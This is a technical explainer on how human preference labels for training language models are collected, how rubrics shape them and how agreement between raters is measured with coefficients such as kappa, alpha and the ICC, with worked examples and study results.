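# Rubric design and the reliability of human preference labels from novice and expert raters

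## Preference labels, rubrics and the people who apply them

Developers train many AI language models on human judgements of quality. A rater, also called an annotator or labeller, reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one they think is better. This record is a preference label, which can also show a tie or the strength of the preference. A rubric is the set of written criteria and instructions that raters use to judge responses. Developers collect preference labels because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good response, but most people can pick the better of two. Training on these labels is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

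Raters often disagree about which response is better. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each labeled by four raters, contains the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, such as style. The other takes 53 words and leaves the choice to personal preference. The raters split, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes to verbosity. One rater might have chosen the long response because someone who asks such a question wants help deciding, while another might have chosen the short one because a casual question does not call for an essay.

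Neither rater has made a mistake. They would have agreed if the instructions had told them either to prefer a response that gives the user reasons for a choice over a shorter one that gives none, or to prefer the shorter response whenever the prompt specifies neither the recipient nor the occasion. These two instructions lead to opposite labels, so agreement under either one cannot show that the label is right.

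Splits of this kind are common. Zhang and colleagues found splits in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They had excluded pairs on which raters recorded only ties or slight preferences. They then read samples of the divided pairs and noted one or more causes for each. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in a response played a part in only 14% and 24%. These shares are rough, since the researchers who classified the pairs agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Even so, they are evidence against treating every dissenting label as noise.

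*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the raters, and adds that unclear task wording can make labels inconsistent. Designers can change the wording most easily. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA's raters were asked to judge the substance of a response, and style rarely came up in their written reasons (5.9%). However, a language model did the counting, and raters swayed by a neat layout may well give some other reason.

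### From label to trained model

Raters usually mark their choice on a scale. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in an online textbook on RLHF, shows a five-point version that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version without a tie. Most of this detail disappears before training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally weighted choices of one response over the other. To train the InstructGPT models, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

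The pairs then go into the training of a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to labels. It gives the probability that response A beats response B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead gives A a probability of 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

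For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.13 when the model scored A two points above B and 2.13 when it scored A two points below B, and training corrects the scores more strongly in the second case.

Suppose two out of three raters preferred the long answer about necklaces. With all three labels in the training data, the loss for this pair is lowest when the reward model scores the long answer 0.69 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of two thirds. Many developers keep only the majority's choice, and then the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, just as it would after a unanimous vote. Keeping every label helps less in practice than this calculation suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that even when they trained their reward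 models on all the labels, the score gaps were much the same whether raters had disagreed about a pair or not. OpenAI mostly could not see the problem because, to limit costs, it had only one rater label most comparisons.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels. Whatever the raters favoured earlier, deliberately or otherwise, thus shapes responses that no rater has read. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, for example, and its developers suspected that this came partly from their own instruction to reward epistemic humility. (Some later methods, such as direct preference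 optimisation, skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. They depend on the labels just as much.)

A reward model's score predicts which response raters would choose, which may not be the better one. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a request to explain how a US presidential election works. One response said that the assistant did not know and suggested a web search. The other described the Electoral College fluently but gave the number of electors as 270 (there are 538) and the votes needed to win as 250 (it takes 270). The researchers considered the honest response better, but the reward models strongly favoured the fluent one. People had written both responses, whereas the reward models were trained on pairs written by models, and this mismatch may explain part of the failure. The researchers also had not expected their raters to do much fact-checking, and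 the raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

### Reliability, validity and the forms of a rubric

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters label the same items. Test-retest reliability is how consistently one rater labels the same items on two occasions. Two people who choose by tossing coins will agree on about half of all two-way choices, so researchers often report chance-corrected agreement, using coefficients such as kappa and alpha. Validity is whether the labels measure the quality the designer wants to measure. Reliable labels can still lack validity. For example, raters who never check facts could all prefer a fluent but inaccurate account of the Electoral College, and their labels would not be a valid measure of accuracy even though the raters agreed perfectly.

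Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgement. A rater using a holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, such as which answer about the necklace is better. With an analytic rubric, the rater judges each criterion separately, such as accuracy, completeness and length. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add atomic rubrics, in which every item is a yes/no question ("Does the response give a reason for choosing silver?"). They regard holistic rubrics as more of a precursor to true rubrics, because holistic rubrics don't set out separate criteria.

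Projects often combine the forms. Raters for InstructGPT's evaluations gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 7 and also answered yes/no questions, such as whether the response failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but raters had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text, so they replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether the response denigrates a protected class.

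A designer can also add a reference anchor, which is a fixed example, level description or comparison response that gives all raters the same standard. For the necklace question, a model answer of about 100 words would show raters what length to expect. A rule-based procedure goes further by using fixed questions or ordered rules to turn observations about the responses into a label. In the short procedure for InstructGPT's final evaluation, the more truthful and harmless response normally wins, but the more helpful one wins if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. For the training data, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first. A rater who correctly followed both sets of instructions could therefore have given the same pair opposite labels in the two phases.

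Novice raters have no special training in the subject they judge, while expert raters have professional or graduate-level knowledge of it. Long practice in labelling does not make someone an expert in this sense, though studies define the two groups differently. How much expertise can help depends on the task. Anyone can look up the number of electors, but choosing between the two necklace answers is a judgement-based task, in which the quality of an answer depends on weighing considerations or on taste.

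### Whose standard the raters apply

A designer first has to decide whose opinion the label should record. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, which asks raters to apply the designer's standard, from descriptive labelling, which asks for their own view. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful wants descriptive ones.

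The decision also determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. In prescriptive work, a disagreement is a problem to fix, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive work, it may be the information the designer wanted or it may be a rater's mistake, and there is no reference label to tell which. A prescriptive designer would respond to the split over the necklace by writing a rule about length, while a descriptive designer would keep both labels.

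Both approaches have drawbacks. Guidelines never foresee every case, so raters fill the gaps with personal judgement, and somebody has to choose the standard, perhaps without hearing from the people it affects. But written guidelines can be inspected and criticised, and in an experiment on hate speech Röttger and colleagues found that detailed ones raised agreement. Descriptive labelling needs many raters per item before it can represent a population. One study they cite collected labels from 641 people for only 15 texts. Taking a majority vote afterwards would discard the differences of opinion that descriptive labelling is meant to record. Röttger and colleagues most sharply criticise projects that never choose between the two approaches and end up with labels that neither represent a population's opinions nor follow a chosen standard.

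Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a developer should give weight to a rater's judgement in the first place. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide, in which case the designers can overrule any label they dislike. Raters may supply evidence, about a fact or about what a community believes, and then a developer who disregards it is being irrational. Or raters may hold authority of their own, as a kind of small legislature whose decisions bind the developer because of whom the members represent. The consequences for a labelling project differ considerably:

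| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | A question that fits | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which response fits company policy better? | Designers' own labels; agreement among raters |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters |
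| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks is suitable |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks is suitable |

Extension corresponds closely to prescriptive labelling, but evidence is harder to place. A pharmacist who checks a dosage gives a personal judgement, as in descriptive labelling. Yet if two pharmacists name different doses for the same patient, at least one of them may well be wrong, and the designer should find out why. Telling raters to "give your own view" therefore does not determine how the designer should interpret their disagreements.

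Coyne recommends separate labelling projects for separate qualities, with raters in the extension role for tone of voice, the evidence role for factual accuracy and the authority role for political controversies. This would cost more, and it leaves open how to weigh the results against each other. The authority role also seems far from ordinary practice, because it requires a representative group and a developer who has agreed to be bound by its judgments, and a contractor working alone has neither. Coyne also suggests that vague instructions, which leave raters guessing at their role, may partly explain low agreement. This is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment to support it.

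### InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 data

Two projects from 2022 took nearly opposite approaches. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's data as evidence. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels. Candidates also wrote sample responses to delicate prompts. Those who passed received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues report that these raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed more often (77.3%, ±1.3). These figures give no sign that screening raised agreement among raters, although OpenAI had also screened for other things, such as sensitivity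 to harmful content.

Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, though it gave them some guidance, including the advice that lying is not helpful. Bai and colleagues selected raters for the quality of their writing, without checking how their labels compared with anyone else's. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, although roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data at the point of selection. The researchers later labelled about 320 pairs themselves and agreed with the raters on about 63%, which they called poor.

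The gap between 73% and 63% can't be attributed to screening and detailed instructions alone. OpenAI's figure measures agreement among raters, while Anthropic's measures agreement between raters and the company's researchers, who may have held views about helpfulness that they had never passed on. The prompts also differed, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 pairs were a poor sample. Neither percentage corrects for chance agreement. To isolate the effect of instructions, an experiment would have to vary them while raters judge the same responses.

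### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

Models now apply many rubrics, and their verdicts can serve directly as the reward in training. People still write criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), for example, a model judge applied expert-written yes/no items, about seven per prompt. Models can also draft rubrics, but *RubricRAG* (2026) found that those written without examples resembled human ones only moderately. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first model-drafted rubrics scored model text above expert human writing, and repeated revision against expert examples reversed the order. *Rubricon* (2026) reports training on model-written rubrics for health questions and using expert-written rubrics to evaluate the result. People also check model judges. Three experts in *R2-Write* (2026) endorsed 90.3% of the judges' evaluations, though they saw the scores and reasoning before deciding, which may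 have raised the figure. Human preference labels also remain in use, but Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it.

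## How agreement between raters is measured

Percent agreement is the simplest measure of inter-rater reliability. It is the number of items to which two raters gave the same label, divided by the number they both labelled. The 73% for InstructGPT's raters is a percent agreement. The measure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance, which depends on how many options the raters have and how evenly they use them.

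### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters compare responses from model A and model B on 100 prompts, and the models are about equally good:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The raters agreed on 75 of the 100 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters who label the same items, compares this with the agreement expected if their choices were unrelated. Rater 1 chose A on 60% of pairs and Rater 2 on 55%. By chance, both would choose A on 33% of pairs (0.60 × 0.55) and both would choose B on 18% (0.40 × 0.45), so chance agreement is 51%.

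kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

The raters therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than they would by chance.

Now suppose that model A is much better than model B:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 85 | 5 | 90 |
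| Rater 1 chose B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement is now 90%, but chance agreement is 82% (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. Raw agreement has risen by 15 percentage points while kappa has fallen, because a rater who chose A every time without reading anything would still match Rater 1 on 90 pairs. Only the prompts that model B won can provide evidence that both raters are paying attention. Rater 2 agreed with Rater 1 on only five of the ten prompts where Rater 1 preferred B, compared with 30 out of 40 when the models were evenly matched.

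The drop in kappa from 0.49 to 0.44 is too small to mean much by itself. With only 100 pairs, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.66 for the even contest and 0.16 to 0.73 for the lopsided one. The second interval is wider because kappa in the lopsided contest depends heavily on a few exceptions.

For preference labels, kappa also depends on what the letter A stands for. In these tables it stands for a model. Many labelling tools shuffle the order of the responses, and a researcher could instead let A stand for whichever response appeared on the left. Each rater would then choose A about half the time, chance agreement would fall to about 50%, and the same judgements, with the same 90% agreement, would give a kappa of about 0.80. The 0.44 measures how well the raters agree about which prompts the weaker model won, while the 0.80 measures how well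 they agree about which response is better, including the agreement that arises because one model usually wins. Both are reasonable measures, but a study should state which one it reports.

### When almost every label is the same

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, provide a more extreme case. Their benchmark tests whether an AI assistant uses a remembered preference only when it suits the situation. Two people independently checked 200 of its items, each of which pairs a situation that calls for the preference with one that does not. Most of the checks were yes/no judgements, not preference labels, but the arithmetic is the same:

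| Judgement | Number of judgements | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Are the two situations properly matched? | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Does the preference apply here? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

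Both raters considered all 400 preferences valid, so observed and chance agreement are both 100% and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. On matching, one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so observed and chance agreement are both 99.5% and kappa is zero. On naturalness, one rater rejected three requests and the other rejected six different ones, so their agreement was very slightly worse than chance. Raw agreement on whether the preference applies is nearly the same as on matching, but chance agreement is only about 50% because the benchmark is designed so that the answer is "yes" about half the time.

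When a sample contains too few exceptions to the most common label, an undefined or zero kappa is not evidence that the raters were careless. High percent agreement can also occur when raters disagree completely about a rare category. In an example from Artstein, passages about the renaming of genes make up about 200 of the 19,000 words in a set of texts. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 words would still agree on 98% of the text.

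Software can report an undefined kappa as zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, a 2026 evaluation of 89 models, reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed in all 14 cases. When raters agree perfectly, kappa is either 1 or undefined, so this zero probably stands for "undefined".

Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one option dominates. For the lopsided contest between models, AC1 is 0.88. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over AC1. A simulation study recommends it for skewed labels and small samples, while other statisticians object that it assumes a different model of chance and therefore measures something else. A low coefficient can also result from faults in the rubric or the training. *Exposía* (2026), which covers the assessment of academic writing, traces some of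 its negative and undefined values to identifiable faults of this kind and others to rare categories. A designer has to look at the individual disagreements to tell these causes apart.

Lu and colleagues' check also shows that raters can agree with each other and still disagree with a benchmark's label. The two raters agreed almost perfectly about when a preference applied, but for 16 of the 200 pairs they both chose the opposite of the benchmark's original label. All 16 were among the 107 pairs whose situations the researchers had revised before the check.

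### More raters, missing labels and ordered scales

Klein notes that the chance-corrected coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more raters. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averaged over all items. If three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. To calculate chance agreement, the researcher pools all the labels, finds each option's share, and adds up the squares of those shares. Different people can rate different items, but each item must have the same number of labels.

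Randolph's kappa uses the same observed agreement but sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of options, however often raters use them. For k options:

Randolph's kappa = (k × observed agreement − 1) / (k − 1)

The formula for two raters is often called PABAK. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses it to check translations into Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), because the raters accepted nearly all of them and Cohen's kappa would have been uninformative. However, the coefficient rises when options are added, even if nobody uses them. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs, it is 0.50 with two options and 0.67 with four, even if they never choose the other two. When raters accept nearly everything, the coefficient can also be high even if they disagree on every item that either of them rejects.

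Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed part compares labels on the same item. The expected part compares labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Because alpha works from pairs of labels, it can handle items with different numbers of raters, and an item with a single label simply drops out. HelpSteer2, with its three to five raters per pair, would suit alpha better than Fleiss' kappa. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these coefficients, treats alpha for two raters and unordered categories as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. In practice the two are close but not identical, as the contests between models A and B show:

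| Measure | Even contest | Lopsided contest |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The agreement coefficients give nearly the same value when both options are common. When raters choose one option much more often than the other, the value depends more on which coefficient is used than on the raters' choices. Publishing the table of counts avoids much of the argument over which coefficient to use, since readers can then calculate the one they prefer.

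On a five-point preference scale, a rater who chooses "A much better" hardly disagrees with one who chooses "A slightly better". Weighted kappa penalizes such small disagreements less than large ones. With linear weights, a disagreement of one step counts a quarter as much as one of four steps, and with quadratic weights it counts a sixteenth as much. Alpha can weight disagreements similarly and allows more than two raters. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients suit many labelling tasks better than unweighted ones, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

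On a preference scale, moving from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" takes two steps, as does moving from "A much better" to a tie. A coefficient based on steps treats these changes alike, although only the first reverses the label that a reward model learns from. Weighting also doesn't solve the problem of rare categories. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

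For numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 7, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variation between items / (variation between items + variation between raters + remaining error)

If one rater always gives lower marks than another, this version counts that as disagreement. An ordinary correlation ignores that difference because it measures only whether the scores rise and fall together.

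An ICC can describe one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores, and it is higher for the average whenever the raters agree at all. If one rater's reliability is r, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967 and an averaged ICC of 0.996. Agreement was excellent by either measure, but the average of nine raters with an individual reliability of only 0.40 would still have a reliability of 0.86. A project that collects one label per pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, needs the single-rater figure.

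| Type of data | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered options | Cohen's kappa | Low or undefined when one option dominates |
| Three or more raters, equal numbers per item | Fleiss' kappa | Same weakness as Cohen's kappa |
| Options with a fixed chance baseline | Randolph's kappa | Rises with unused options |
| Missing labels or varying numbers of raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on the distance chosen between labels |
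| Ordered scale | Weighted kappa for two raters; alpha for more | Steps may not reflect reversals of preference |
| Numerical scores | ICC | Single rater or average |
| Two-way choice with ties | Any of the above, with the tie as a third option or the midpoint of a scale | Report outright contradictions separately |

### Comparing figures from different studies

Comparing agreement coefficients across studies can be a misleading way to judge which raters were most reliable, even if the studies differ only in how many options raters had. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed 56.0% of the time, for an alpha of 0.118. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters had four options for each comparison. All three agreed on 39.18% of comparisons and two out of three on another 52.54%, so any two raters agreed about 57% of the time on average. The raw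 agreement is almost the same in both studies, but Randolph's kappa is about 0.12 for the two-way choice and 0.42 for the four-way one. The gap would shrink if the *SocialArena* raters seldom used some of their options.

Measured agreement also depends on what counts as one judgement. Lu and colleagues found that their raters agreed 87.72% of the time when each candidate reply counted separately, but only 62.0% of the time when raters had to give the same verdict on all four replies to a situation.

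How ties are counted can change measured agreement even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human raters comparing research ideas gave the same label on 44.0% of comparisons. Agreement rises to 90.0% if it also includes comparisons where one rater chose a tie and the other picked a side. Dropping every comparison with a tie could have given agreement as high as about 81%, depending on how many of the exact matches were themselves ties. A reader who saw only one of these figures could misjudge how well the raters agreed.

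Agreement also depends on which items the designers select. Raters agree more easily on pairs with an obvious winner than on close ones, and a mixture of categories lowers the agreement expected by chance. *UDHRBench* (2026), which examines how models answer questions about human rights, used a reliability check in which at least a third of the 270 answers were deliberately "misaligned" ones. It reports 81.9% agreement and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.801. If misaligned answers were rarer in the full set, the same raters would probably have had a lower kappa on a random sample.

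Describing kappa values in words doesn't remove these differences. On the best-known scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Both contests between models A and B count as "moderate" on this scale, despite raw agreement of 75% and 90%. Papers also use the labels differently. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) calls a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 "substantial", while the geospatial evaluation calls a Cohen's kappa of 0.696 "moderate". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses 0.60 as the standard for strong agreement and adds that many texts require 0.80.

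Small samples make the verbal bands for kappa even less reliable. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI models, two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.40 on one of the three qualities they rated. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, or from "slight" to "substantial". The bands are useful shorthand among people who already know the task, the coefficient and the sample, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to accept raters' labels for training, because that decision depends on what the labels are for.

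### Asking the same rater twice

Two raters may disagree because they have different views, or because each rater's own answers vary from day to day. Test-retest reliability helps distinguish these causes, provided raters cannot see their earlier answers.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) applies this to preferences about personalised responses. Participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Since each person judged answers based on their own life, there was no second rater with an equal claim to know which was better. Ten of the participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons:

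| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A participant's repeated label counted as consistent if the preferred response stayed the same, even if the strength changed from "much" to "slightly". Nearly a third of the labels were still inconsistent, even though the researchers had selected pairs of responses that differed substantially. With only 75 comparisons from ten people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily have arisen by chance. The gap is still plausible, and it fits with Anthropic's decision in 2022 to drop the weakest preferences.

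The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. It predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. A model could exceed the retest rate, however, because the labels from both sessions contain errors. Suppose that a rater has a settled preference and that each label matches it 80% of the time, independently. The two labels will then agree 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20), but a model that always predicted the settled preference would match 80% of the labels. By the same reasoning, a perfect model could match about 85% of the strong preferences. Two different people with identical views and this 20% error rate would also agree only 68% of the time, so agreement near that level doesn't necessarily mean that raters have different opinions.

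*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a retest in which raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. The researchers reversed the order of the responses the second time so that position bias would not look like consistency. Raters repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases (67%) for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The overall figure is close to the 68.0% for personalised responses, but repeating an exact score on a five-point scale is harder than staying on the same side. The overall score changed by only a third of a point on average.

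The study also mixed in pairs of identical responses, and raters gave these the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. This checks whether raters are paying attention and have a basic understanding of the scale. A retest cannot check this, because a rater who misunderstands a question may misunderstand it the same way twice.

### What published studies disclose

Readers often can't make any of these comparisons because papers report no agreement measure. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 natural language processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported no agreement measure for 502 of the 766 tasks from 2018 to 2021 (66%) and 1,103 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025 (58%). Some of these tasks had only one annotator, so agreement did not apply.

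Papers made guidelines available in enough detail to repeat the work for only 34.1% of tasks, although the share rose from 20% in the earlier period to 40% in the later one. They mentioned training for 18.7% of tasks. They gave the annotators' level of expertise for about 47% of all tasks, or 86.5% if we include tasks that the survey classed as needing no special knowledge.

The percentages are approximate. A language model extracted the information, and its alpha against the researchers' agreed labels was 0.606, compared with 0.585 among the human annotators themselves. Guidelines and expertise were among the categories on which the annotators agreed least. The papers may also report more than most, because the researchers searched for titles or abstracts that mentioned annotation.

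Studies that used human judgement to evaluate a model's output disclosed less than those that built a dataset. Papers from 2022 to 2025 that named an agreement measure used Krippendorff's alpha (289 tasks), Fleiss' kappa (272) and Cohen's kappa (268) about equally often.

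## Scoring against criteria or comparing two responses

A designer has two ways to find out which of two responses a rater considers better. The rater can score each response separately, and the designer then compares the scores. Or the rater can read the responses side by side and choose the better one, a method education researchers call comparative judgement.

Raters who score responses often work through an analytic rubric, while raters who compare them usually give one holistic verdict. These pairings are conventional, but a rater can also give a single response one overall mark out of five, or compare two responses on accuracy alone. An experiment that tests analytic scoring against holistic comparison changes both the task (scoring or comparing) and the use of separate criteria, so it can't show which change made the difference.

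### Why either form might be more consistent

Criteria can raise agreement by narrowing what raters consider, as a rule about length would for the necklace question. But someone has to think of every important quality in advance, and raters may ignore whatever the rubric leaves out. Scores on different criteria may also be less independent than they look, because raters who like a response overall tend to score it higher on every criterion, a tendency known as the halo effect.

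Raters don't need a shared scale to compare two responses. A generous rater might give the responses a 5 and a 4 while a strict one gives them a 3 and a 2, but both prefer the first. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, trace the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one.

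### Turning scores into preferences

The simplest way to convert two scores into a preference is to subtract one from the other. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had raters score responses from 1 to 5. They labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred and equal scores as "no preference", and used the difference as the strength of the preference. They capped the difference at two points to match a scale that ended at "much better", so a 5 against a 1 got the same label as a 4 against a 2.

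How often separate scores for two responses tie depends partly on how much of the scale a rater uses. If the marks for the two responses were unrelated, a rater who used all five marks equally often would give ties on 20% of pairs, and one who used only 3s and 4s, equally often, would give ties on 50%. A tie doesn't necessarily mean that the rater thinks the responses are equally good. Totals from an analytic rubric can also tie when the responses differ a great deal, for example when one gives reasons but no recommendation and the other gives a recommendation but no reasons. Giving the criteria different weights breaks some of these ties, but the winner then depends on the weights.

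In a direct comparison, the designer chooses whether to allow ties. Forcing a choice produces a usable label for every pair, but a guess then looks the same as a firm preference unless raters also record its strength. If raters can choose a tie, a model of their choices has to account for it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, use Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model. With d again standing for the score of A minus the score of B:

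P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + v × e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = v × e^(−d/2) / (1 + e^(−d) + v × e^(−d/2))

The number v represents how readily raters call a tie. When v is zero, the first formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When v is 0.5, two equally good responses tie 20% of the time. If A leads by two points, A wins 76% of the time, B wins 10%, and 14% are ties.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with rankings 60% of the time, for both human and AI raters. People sometimes gave the denser response a higher rating but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two. Models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when evaluators compared responses, but not when they scored them. A developer who tests two training methods using only ratings or only rankings may therefore reach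 a conclusion that the other format would not support.

### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues tested both forms on legal work with help from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Snorkel AI, which supplies expert data. Harvey provided 30 tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour or drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Each task had its own rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, which awarded points for substance, structure and style and deducted them for faults such as invented facts. Legal experts wrote and reviewed the rubrics before the study, and a separate group of lawyers applied them.

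To compare the two forms of question fairly, the researchers needed a standard that came from neither. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for responses that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for every task. The researchers then measured how well each form of question recovered the intended order.

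The raters were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10). They received the tasks in random order and alternated between rubric and comparison forms. For each task, a lawyer read one response from each level and either scored all three on the rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, and nobody judged the same task in both forms. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

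| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level response | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level response won, with tied rubric scores counting as half a win. Guessing would give 50%. The win rates of the two forms differ by 12.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

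To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the judgements on a task and ranked the three levels. The intended order gives a correlation of 1, the reverse order gives −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5. The gap of 0.758 has an interval of 0.494 to 1.021.

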